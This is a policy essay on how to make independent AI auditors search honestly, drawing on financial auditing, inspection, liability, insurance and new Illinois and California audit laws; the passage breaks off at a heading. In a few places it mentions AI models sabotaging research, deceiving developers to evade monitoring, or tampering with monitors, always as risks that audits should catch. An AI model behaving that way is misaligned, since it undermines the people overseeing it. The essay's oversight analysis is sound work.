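People inside the company already know about some of the worst problems, and they need a reason to report them rather than search for them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1m. If it collected $20m, the award would be $2m to $6m, enough to make up for a damaged career.

There is some evidence that awards work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in that industry, compared with 14% in others. The industries differ in other ways too, so awards may not explain the whole gap.

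Awards paid as a percentage of a penalty would fit AI only partly, because a company that ignores a dangerous test result may not have broken any law. A regulator could offer fixed sums for confirmed information instead, but it would need a budget and someone able to judge the tips. Percentage awards also give insiders a reason to wait while the harm and the likely penalty grow. But the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and insiders who wait risk someone else reporting first.

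American law generally denies whistleblower awards to auditors for what they learn in a legally required audit of a company's accounts. Otherwise, an auditor might leave a problem out of the report and take it to the regulator for an award. The same exclusion would make sense for organisations that evaluate AI, but not for an employee who sees their own firm suppress a finding.

### Why accountants may not take contingent fees

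The American accounting profession forbids auditors to work for a contingent fee, which includes any fee that depends on the "finding or result" of the work. The obvious reason is that a fee payable only for a clean opinion would buy clean opinions, but the rule also bars a fee that rises when the auditor finds something wrong.

One reason for a ban this broad is that an auditor who earns more from bad news has a motive to exaggerate it, and readers can't easily tell an exaggerated finding from a sound one. Another is that the client could use the payment to bargain. It could agree to pay for three minor findings if the auditor dropped a serious one, or dispute the bonus until the auditor softened the wording. A flat fee settled in advance leaves less to negotiate while the auditor is writing the report.

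The same ban would seem to stop an AI developer from paying its auditor a discovery bonus, which is one of the few ways to give an auditor a financial reason to search for problems. Whether a particular AI law prohibits such bonuses depends on its wording. The ban is workable in financial auditing partly because inspectors and courts punish auditors for careless work. AI evaluators mostly don't face such punishment yet.

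A third party could pay the bonus instead. The advice against outcome-contingent pay in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* concerns payments from the assessed developer, which leaves room for payments from someone else. It might work like this:

1. Before the audit, the developer pays $1m into an independent fund. The fund uses $600,000 for the evaluator's fixed fee and sets aside $400,000 for bonuses.
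2. The evaluator sends each claimed finding to the developer and to a small panel of experts at the same time. The developer may comment but has no vote.
3. The panel, whose members receive a flat daily rate, repeats the test and sets the severity.
4. The fund pays the bonus, or deducts a charge if the panel rejects the claim.
5. Any money left over goes towards other companies' audits. If it went back to the developer, the developer would profit from every rejected claim.

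This removes the developer's leverage, and the panel's check limits exaggeration. The evaluator would still earn more from bad news, so a ban on all contingent fees, whoever pays them, would rule the scheme out. Even without such a ban, the person who signs the overall conclusion should get a flat fee. Bonuses suit factual findings that someone else can reproduce, such as a jailbreak that works in 80% of attempts, but not judgements about whether a company's safety case is convincing, because a panel could only substitute its own opinion.

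Giving the two jobs to separate organisations may also solve the legal problem. One would search for flaws and earn bonuses, and the other would audit the company for a flat fee, using the confirmed flaws as evidence.

Paying the bonus through a fund doesn't protect the evaluator's future access. In the original example, reporting a problem cost the evaluator an expected $1m in future work, and a $50,000 bonus would not make up for that. The developer's engineers may also become less helpful once they know the evaluator earns money from each weakness they mention. Planted flaws avoid much of this difficulty because the payment depends on how well the evaluator searches a test system, not on what it concludes about the real one. Even a developer could fund the payment with less risk of influencing the verdict, provided that someone else plants the flaws and scores the results.

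## Holding auditors to account: inspection, liability and insurance

Bonuses reward an evaluator for finding problems, but someone has to fund them and judge each claim. Financial auditing relies mostly on penalties. An auditor that misses or hides a problem can be criticised by an inspector, lose its licence, pay damages or lose clients. These penalties depend on someone noticing the bad work, which is harder in AI because a missed danger may never become apparent, standards are unsettled and few people can repeat the tests.

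### What Arthur Andersen had to lose

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms and had thousands of other clients. According to DeAngelo's "collateral bond" theory, fear of losing those clients should have kept the firm honest.

Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the American audit regulator, blames the way Andersen made decisions. He said the firm gave the partner who signed each audit the final word on the accounting (Ho 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). Andersen's technical experts told the Enron partner what the accounting should be, and he ignored them.

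So one partner decided whether to risk the whole firm's reputation. If a firm has 1,000 equal partners, a partner who risks $1bn of its value risks only $1m of their own, and may lose more than that if their biggest client leaves. An AI evaluator with an excellent reputation could have the same weakness if a project leader can overrule everyone else, so a colleague with no stake in the project should be able to block the report.

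Andersen staff also destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had mostly collapsed. The penalty came too late for Enron's investors, and it left only four very large audit firms, so governments have good reason to avoid destroying another. AI can spare even fewer evaluators, so smaller, earlier penalties would be a more credible threat.

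### Repeating the work or reading the file

Back-checks, like the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, test whether an auditor's results were right. Inspectors can also review the auditor's working papers to see whether it did the work properly. These papers record what the auditor examined, what it saw and how it reached its conclusion. Aobdia, who studies audit inspections, notes that American inspectors can fault an audit for poor work even if the client's accounts were correct. Inspectors of AI audits could likewise penalise a careless search before any disaster happens.

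Suppose again, as in the flat-fee model, that a proper search costs $0.2m, one system in five has a problem and 10% of missed problems surface on their own. The evaluator receives no bonus and loses no future work by reporting. The table shows how large the penalty for a poor search must be to make a proper one worthwhile.

| How a poor search comes to light | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| Only if a missed problem surfaces | $10m |
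| Also if a second team, which finds 90% of problems, repeats one audit in five | $3.8m |
| Or, instead of a repeat, if inspectors read one file in five | $0.9m |

The penalty can be much smaller when inspectors read the evaluator's files, because they can penalise a poor search even if the system was sound. The last figure assumes that inspectors recognise every poor search and never penalise a good one. If they recognised only half of the poor ones, the penalty would have to be about $1.7m.

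But an inspector who only reads files may miss an auditor who invents results. The Gujarat auditors who made up pollution readings could have kept tidy records of them. AI evaluators leave more to check, since a good file would hold every prompt, answer and score, and the developer's servers keep their own logs of the queries. An inspector could compare the file with the logs. Someone should still repeat part of the work behind the most important conclusions.

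When few people can rerun a test, a second reviewer can still rescore some of the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance, or it would mislead. If two reviewers each flagged 5% of transcripts at random, they would still agree on about 90% of them, because both would pass nearly everything.

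Inspections also need to be hard to predict. Logothetis, who spent 40 years at the accounting firm EY, told investors that big firms identify the clients whose audits are most likely to attract inspectors and "send an army of people" to review the working papers. The inspectors then choose about 55 audits out of thousands, partly by risk and partly at random. The extra review may improve the files it covers, but it makes them a poor guide to the firm's other audits.

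### The American audit inspector

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Until then, American audit firms had largely reviewed one another. The PCAOB is a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. In one round, its inspectors reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*.

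Several studies suggest that these inspections improve audits. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Defond and Lennox (2017) examined audits of the procedures companies use to prevent errors in their accounts. They found that after inspectors reported higher deficiency rates in an audit firm's work of this kind, the firm gave more clients an adverse opinion. Their analysis controlled for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected all firms in the same year.

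More adverse opinions could mean that auditors were finding more weaknesses, or that they were criticising more to protect themselves. A comparison between auditors that the PCAOB could inspect and auditors that it couldn't gives better evidence. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses. Their clients also manipulated earnings less, which an auditor can't bring about just by adding warnings.

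Inspections also seem to affect audits whose files inspectors would not read. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied companies outside the United States that were not subject to American regulation but had PCAOB-inspected auditors. Their financial reporting improved after the inspection, so Shroff could compare them with similar companies whose reporting had not improved in this way. If auditors had only tidied the files of their American-listed clients, these companies should not have benefited.

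These results don't show how many frauds inspected auditors still miss. They also come from a profession with detailed standards and long experience of keeping files, so a new AI inspector might achieve less at first.

### Who checks the inspector

The PCAOB's recent inspection results are a warning to anyone who wants to copy its model. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions a sharp fall in the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms together, this share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been 14% to 17%. EY's rate was 37% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. By the article's calculation, the odds that chance explains the latest combined drop are about 1 in 14,000.

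Either the audits improved greatly or the inspector became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings privately before the public sees a report. The latest reports on the four firms were dated over a span of two months, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The analyst suspects that some firms got findings removed, but admits that this is speculation because the process is secret.

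A low deficiency rate is as hard for outsiders to interpret as a clean audit report. An inspector of AI auditors could make the rate easier to interpret by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after a challenge, and why. Someone could also test the inspector by secretly giving it a few audit files with known defects, much as evaluators are tested with planted flaws.

Logothetis wants inspectors to pay more attention to how each audit firm controls quality across all its work, though he says he doesn't want them to inspect fewer audits. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks an airline's maintenance systems instead of inspecting a sample of its planes. Inspecting Andersen's quality controls might have caught its habit of letting partners overrule experts. But a firm can have excellent written procedures and ignore them, and the FAA's record with the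 Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a regulator can miss when it relies on a company's own checks.

The PCAOB has approved a $350m budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear, and plans to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). An AI inspector that focused on demonstrable damage would ignore most of the failures that matter, because a model that was not properly tested may cause no visible harm for years.

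### An inspector for AI, and what it could fairly expect

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI. Governments would approve its standards. It would inspect audits, partly by having another auditor with the same access repeat them, and could impose fines or withdraw accreditation. To make it harder to capture, several governments would appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing, and its funding would come from varied sources. The PCAOB's dependence on the SEC is a good reason to spread control this way, though American developers may object to letting foreign governments help choose who sees their confidential information.

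Passing such laws takes time, so Brundage and colleagues also want donors, insurers and AI companies to fund public assessments of auditors' work at least every quarter. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, runs a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. It has accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). METR refuses such donations, and a body that grades auditors probably should too.

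An inspector also has to decide which failures were the auditor's fault. The paper's four "AI Assurance Levels" help because they define how much an audit should be able to detect. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it should catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Anything the developer hides, and abilities that are hard to draw out |
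| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1m or more | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

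An auditor that misses a secret training run has probably failed if it was working at level 3, but not if it was working at level 1, the lowest, where auditors take the developer's statements largely at face value. From level 3 up, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

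A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny could also take advantage of the levels by buying the cheapest audit and advertising that it had passed. Every summary of the result should therefore name the level and list what an audit at that level can't detect.

### Licences and accreditation

In November 2026, the PCAOB revoked the registration of 97 audit firms, the largest mass revocation in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). Without registration, a firm cannot audit listed companies in the United States. AI evaluators mostly don't need a licence to work, so losing accreditation would hurt them only if regulators, insurers or customers insisted on accredited evaluators.

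A regulator's threat to remove an evaluator is also weak if no other organisation can do the same tests, such as tests for sabotage. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with separate endorsements for specialties such as alignment and biosecurity, which would allow smaller penalties. An evaluator could lose one endorsement and keep the others. A regulator could also suspend the person who led a bad audit and let the organisation continue.

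BSA, a software trade group, thinks it is too early for states to license AI auditors. In a letter opposing a California bill, BSA (2026) objected that applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work or independently validated methods. A state could end up endorsing auditors of very different quality. BSA has an interest in fewer outside audits, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft and it would rather have companies assess their own impacts. Its point about validation is still a good one. Testing whether applicants can find flaws deliberately planted in a system would be a better way to license them than checking a list of qualifications.

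The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, have combined two kinds of check in one form of accreditation. An accounting firm examines a company's controls under SOC 2, and technical testers certify its AI agents under AIUC-1, a standard for their security, safety and reliability. The testers return every quarter, according to *Schellman CEO* by Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. The offering is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

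Quarterly retesting suits products that change constantly. The accounting half also already has a check on auditors, because accounting firms review one another's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has given these reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements. Peer review is weaker than inspection by an outsider, particularly in a small field where reviewers may later need a favourable review from the firm they are reviewing.

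According to Schellman, AIUC itself provides certification, auditing and insurance. In 2026 it also certified an AI agent belonging to KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. KPMG's announcement quotes an AIUC founder on "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" between them. If KPMG later audits other companies against AIUC's standard, AIUC and KPMG will each have a commercial reason to judge the other favorably. The scheme covers agents that businesses use, so it doesn't address whether a developer's unreleased model is sabotaging research.

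### Careful, cautious or absent

Courts can make an auditor pay people who relied on a bad report. Whether this makes auditors more careful depends on whether courts can tell good work from bad. Suppose an auditor that skips a $200,000 search for problems has a 1% chance of losing a $20m lawsuit. If the search cut that chance to 0.1%, it would save the auditor $180,000 on average, nearly as much as it cost. But if judges often blamed careful auditors, and the chance fell only to 0.8%, the search would save just $40,000. Liability would then do little to encourage searching, and the auditor would protect itself in other ways.

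The easiest way for an evaluator to limit its liability is to promise less. For example, it can truthfully say that it found no sign of danger in a short test with limited access. Such a statement is useful if it reflects the work, but an evaluator can also deliberately do less work so that it only has to make a narrow claim. Assurance levels would limit this by specifying what each kind of audit must include.

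Standards would also help courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in American negligence cases because courts ask what was reasonable, not merely what was common. An evaluator might therefore be liable for a shallow test even if its competitors' tests were just as shallow. BSA worries that companies will come to need supposedly voluntary audits to defend themselves in court.

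Some evaluators would leave the market or never enter it. If an audit would earn $50,000 in profit before an expected legal cost of $200,000, no sensible firm will accept it at that price. American judges have long worried about this. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make auditors pay a lender for ordinary negligence, because a single mistake could expose them to claims with no clear limit. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditors have far less capital than developers and may decline to examine the riskiest systems, where their work is most valuable.

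A cap on damages would keep more evaluators in the market. In this example, a $2m cap cuts the expected legal cost from $200,000 to $20,000. Without inspection, a cap that low would also remove most of the reason to search, because the flat-fee model required a $10m penalty when poor work was discovered only if a problem surfaced. The required penalty fell to $0.9m when inspectors read one file in five, so modest liability can work alongside inspection. Very large damages add little when the evaluator has only a few million dollars to lose.

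The effect of liability on evaluators also depends on who can sue. Lawsuits by injured customers punish evaluators for missing or hiding problems, but a developer might sue because an honest report hurt its share price, and fear of such a suit discourages reporting. The law should treat the two kinds of suit differently, and the targeted safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues favour could do so. They also warn against giving developers a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit.

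### Making reputation depend on quality

Clients can punish a careless auditor only if they know about its record. Even in accounting, where the PCAOB publishes its inspection reports, clients don't automatically receive them. At an event covered in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*, a member of a corporate audit committee said he has to request his auditor's inspection reports and suggested requiring firms to provide them every year, an idea Logothetis liked.

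The sceptical analyst on the CLS Blue Sky Blog wants audit committees to ask their auditors which draft findings disappeared before publication. A company buying an AI model could similarly ask an evaluator how many of its results others have repeated and how many held up. If an oversight body published the answers, an evaluator could build a reputation for finding problems without waiting for a disaster that a rival had failed to foresee.

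### Insurers in place of auditors

If developers had to carry liability insurance, their insurers would look for problems and pay when they missed them. AI Frontiers argues that this requirement would put "insurers' own capital behind risk assessments", and prefers it to letting developers hire verifiers.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500m in insured damage, so the insurer expects to pay $10m. A hidden flaw would double the chance, raising the expected payout to $20m. If one developer in five has such a flaw, finding out is worth about $2m to the insurer on average, ten times the cost of the search in the flat-fee model. An insurer that finds the flaw can raise the price, demand a repair or refuse to cover the developer, so it has a reason to search without a bonus or penalty from anyone else.

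Insurers may also pay for research that helps everyone. In an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, a supporter points to fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, a benefit the homeowner ignores but an insurer covering most of the street takes into account. An insurer that covered most frontier developers might similarly fund better tests for all of them.

**Price competition.** Developers could still shop around. In the example, an insurer that never searches for flaws would expect to pay $12m a year in claims per developer and might charge every developer that amount. Developers that know they have a flaw would choose this insurer, because one that searched would charge them $20m a year. The lax insurer would lose about $8m a year on each of them in the long run. But there is a 66% chance that any one flawed developer causes no claim for ten years, so the lax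 insurer might seem to have the better approach for a decade.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a possible remedy in which the law makes developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. Developers would then have a reason to monitor each other and might set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. No member could save money by ignoring problems, at least if the others could see what it was doing. However, developers would have to reveal their secrets to a body partly owned by their competitors, and perhaps none of them would want to investigate a weakness they all shared.

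Insurers have little experience of AI losses and poor information about current risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk but not to verify their customers' defences. Some would rather avoid AI altogether. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

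Supporters can reply that an insurer doesn't need decades of loss data if it can examine the risk directly. Miles Brundage told Fortune that insurers might require audits before they cover companies that depend on AI. Evaluators would still be needed, but insurers would hire them instead of developers. An insurer that will bear the losses has much less reason than a developer to want a lenient evaluator.

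Insurers have too little reason to look for flaws that could cause losses beyond any insurer's capital. Suppose a policy pays at most $1bn, and a flaw adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100bn disaster. Finding the flaw is worth $100m a year to society but only $1m to the insurer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising more capital through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurs. Regulators could make developers issue these bonds as a condition of a licence.

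Trout (2024) proposes instead that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers according to their risk. Developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training computation would have to take part. Both proposals give somebody a financial reason to prevent a wider range of losses. Neither covers human extinction, as Trout accepts, because no government would be left to pay. A government may also find it politically hard to charge a favoured developer the right price.

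A liability insurer cares only about damage its customer has to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that under current American law, people harmed by AI generally have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove because AI has few established precautions. The essay proposes making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and Trout also favours strict liability for developers.

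Stricter liability would give insurers more reason to look for problems, but it only applies when a victim can trace the harm to a model. Nobody would file a claim because a model had quietly weakened its developer's safety research. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI products, and much less well for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. That seems right, since ordinary failures are common enough to price and usually have an identifiable victim.

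Insurers also have much more incentive to find problems than to report them. An insurer that finds a dangerous flaw can raise the premium and tell nobody, and it may want to keep what it has learned from rival insurers. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore also have to require insurers to report serious findings to a regulator.

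## What current laws and agreements require

Lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI audits, though compulsory insurance for AI developers is still mostly an idea. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California and Connecticut regulate auditors that developers may choose to hire. The European Union has a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and six American companies have signed an accord with the White House. Under all of these arrangements, the developer normally chooses its own auditor.

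| | Illinois | California | Connecticut | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Outside tests of high-risk models, for companies that sign | No, but the companies have promised one |
| Who selects the auditor and pays? | The developer | Normally the developer | The developer selects from up to five approved IVOs and would normally pay | The developer selects; no rule on payment | The developer |
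| Contingent fees | The developer may not pay them | No separate ban, except in accountants' own code | Each IVO's own policy | No specific rule | No rule |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | None that would impair independence | Each IVO's own policy | No financial dependence on the developer | No rule beyond the word "independent" |
| Later employment with the developer | No rule | Not during the audit | Each IVO's own policy | No specific rule | No rule |
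| Who gets the report? | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | The developer | The attorney general gets a yearly report from each IVO | The EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows | A committee of the developer's board |
| Who redacts it? | The developer | No duty to publish | No specific rule | The developer, in its public summary | No duty to publish |
| Who can penalise the auditor? | Nobody, under the act | The state, by removing it from a register | The state, by withdrawing approval | Nobody, under the code | Nobody |

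### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* into law on 6 July 2026. Its audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500m in revenue the year before. Each must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies.

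The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's main section, which requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish safety summaries when it releases a new model, and avoid materially misleading statements about these risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage.

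The company writes the framework itself, including the thresholds at which it will take extra precautions. Suppose it promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 90% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, although most experts would have chosen 60%. If the model scores 80% and the company does nothing, an honest auditor may have to report that it complied. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but the act requires recommendations only on how to ensure compliance, not on whether the thresholds make sense.

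Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Auditors will therefore have a lot of freedom to decide how thoroughly to look for problems.

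The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That clearly excludes an audit firm that owns shares in the developer, or one in which the developer has invested. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", and other cases are less clear. Apollo Research wants to sell monitoring tools to frontier AI companies, and a large accounting firm might earn more from a developer's consulting contracts than from its audit. A court could treat income from the tools or the consulting as a financial interest or as ordinary business.

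The act relies mainly on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest among individual members of the audit team. The report must name the members, list their conflicts and explain how the auditor manages conflicts. So an analyst who owned some of the developer's shares could probably take part if the report disclosed the shares. The act doesn't require a cooling-off period before or after the audit.

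The developer may pay its auditor but may not make any payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results. This rules out both a bonus from the developer for finding problems and payment for a clean report. The wording restricts only the developer, so a donor or a government could still pay such a bonus. A bonus from an independent fund that the developer paid into would be riskier, because a court might decide that the developer's money depended on the results. A reward for finding planted flaws looks safer, since those aren't results of the audit.

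The Illinois act doesn't make it harder for a developer to drop a tough auditor. The developer hires an auditor each year, doesn't have to explain a change, and could ask several firms for their preliminary views first. The act's financial incentives are therefore weak. In the flat-fee model, the developer's bonus stays at zero and the penalty for reporting remains. The audit may still find a lot, because a yearly inspection of the files is more scrutiny than most developers have had.

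### What an Illinois auditor sees and who reads the report

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever they publish under the act. This improves on one-off contracts, under which the developer decides what to show. But the act doesn't mention running tests on a model, so an auditor that wanted to repeat the developer's evaluations would have to argue that the model itself counts as "materials".

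The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. The security reasons are understandable, but strict rules would make it difficult to check the auditor's work later, because an auditor without notes or copies can't show an inspector how it reached its conclusion.

The report then follows this route:

1. The auditor gives its signed report to the developer.
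2. The developer decides what to redact. It may remove what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes the redacted version with a summary, and sends the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
4. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

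The agency and the attorney general may ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a copy "with redactions". If the attorney general sued, a court might order the developer to hand over the full text, but officials would first need grounds to sue, and those grounds could be in a redacted passage.

The developer has to describe each redaction and justify it as far as security allows. That helps, but nobody else has to agree with the justification, and the auditor has no right to publish an objection. Suppose an audit found that a monitor missed 15% of sabotage attempts. The developer could remove the figure, arguing that it would help an attacker. The auditor would know that the public version left out the main finding, but a confidentiality agreement could prevent the auditor from telling anyone.

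The following year's audit is a partial remedy. The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of published materials, so it can read the previous year's full report. It can also judge whether the earlier redactions were necessary, because the rules on redaction are in the section it audits. This check would be much more useful if a different auditor did the second audit, because an auditor that stays on may not want to reopen a dispute with its client.

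### Whistleblowers and penalties in Illinois

The act's whistleblower protection probably doesn't cover the auditor's staff. It protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition doesn't specify the employer, so a lawyer could argue that an auditor's analyst qualifies. But the surrounding rules are clearly written for the developer's staff. For example, the developer has to notify covered employees of their rights, and large developers have to give them a way to report concerns anonymously.

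These rules also restrict only the developer. If an audit firm fired an analyst for warning the attorney general about a client, the analyst would have to rely on other law, such as Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which the new act leaves in force.

Members of the public, presumably including auditors, will be able to report critical safety incidents to the state. Most incidents on the act's list involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test and this materially raises catastrophic risk. An analyst who learned that a company was about to release a model with weak safeguards would usually have no incident to report, and might break a confidentiality agreement by raising the matter anyway.

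Only developers face penalties under the act. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for each later one. Failing to have an independent audit is a violation, and hiring an auditor with a forbidden financial interest probably counts as failing to have one, so a developer could be fined for its auditor's conflict of interest. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1m is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is no more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of what a moderately deep audit costs. A developer that cared only about the first fine would save no money by auditing properly, although skipping a compulsory audit would attract a lot of bad publicity.

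An auditor that does careless work faces no penalty under the Illinois act. The state has not set up an inspector of auditors or required auditors to be licensed, and the act gives private parties no right to sue. Auditors may still be liable under ordinary negligence or fraud law.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with a companion law, AB 1405. Some earlier commentary describes SB 813 as a failed bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have given developers sued over harm from a certified model a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The final version does not include this presumption.

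The remaining provisions set out a plan for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency has to convene working groups on standards and set out how it will select and regulate IVOs. Each IVO will later report to the agency and the legislature every year. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and they have less reason to do so without the legal presumption. Customers, insurers or a later law might give them another reason.

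AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 must first join a state register. A covered audit examines the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registration mostly requires disclosure. Auditors must list their certifications, describe their methods and explain any claims they make about accuracy, but they don't have to pass a test. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

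The law's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for what it is auditing.
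- People on the audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are taking part.

The final law lets an auditor start negotiating a job with the client days after signing a favourable report. An earlier version would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The agency could restore the bar, since the law lets it adopt further professional standards on independence.

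Such additions would largely not apply to licensed accountants, because the law treats them as meeting its standards for independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules ban contingent fees, which AB 1405 doesn't mention separately. For other auditors, a fee that depended on a clean report would probably count as a tie that impairs independence. A bonus for finding problems is harder to classify, so the agency should settle the question before 2029.

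A report under AB 1405 has to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. If every AI evaluation came with such a list, readers could tell a shallow test from a thorough one. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the client, so outsiders may never see the list. Auditors also have to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, which an inspector could review.

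AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees only when they report the firm itself. The firm may not stop them from telling the state that it has broken the law's rules, or retaliate against them if they do. An analyst could therefore report the firm if a manager deleted a finding, but would not clearly be protected for reporting a danger at the developer. Neither California's protection nor Illinois's seems to have been written to cover that second case, even though outside auditors may be the only people who have seen the evidence and don't depend on the developer for a salary.

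California can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The state can also refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the accountancy board investigates instead.

It is unclear how often AB 1405's rules for auditors will apply. California's law on frontier AI doesn't require a yearly audit, so few frontier developers have to hire the auditors the state regulates. Illinois does require audits, but they probably won't count as covered audits, even if they take place in San Francisco, because AB 1405 calls for auditors to list the California laws under which they work. The Illinois audits may therefore be done by auditors whom Illinois barely regulates.

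Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Connecticut's pilot

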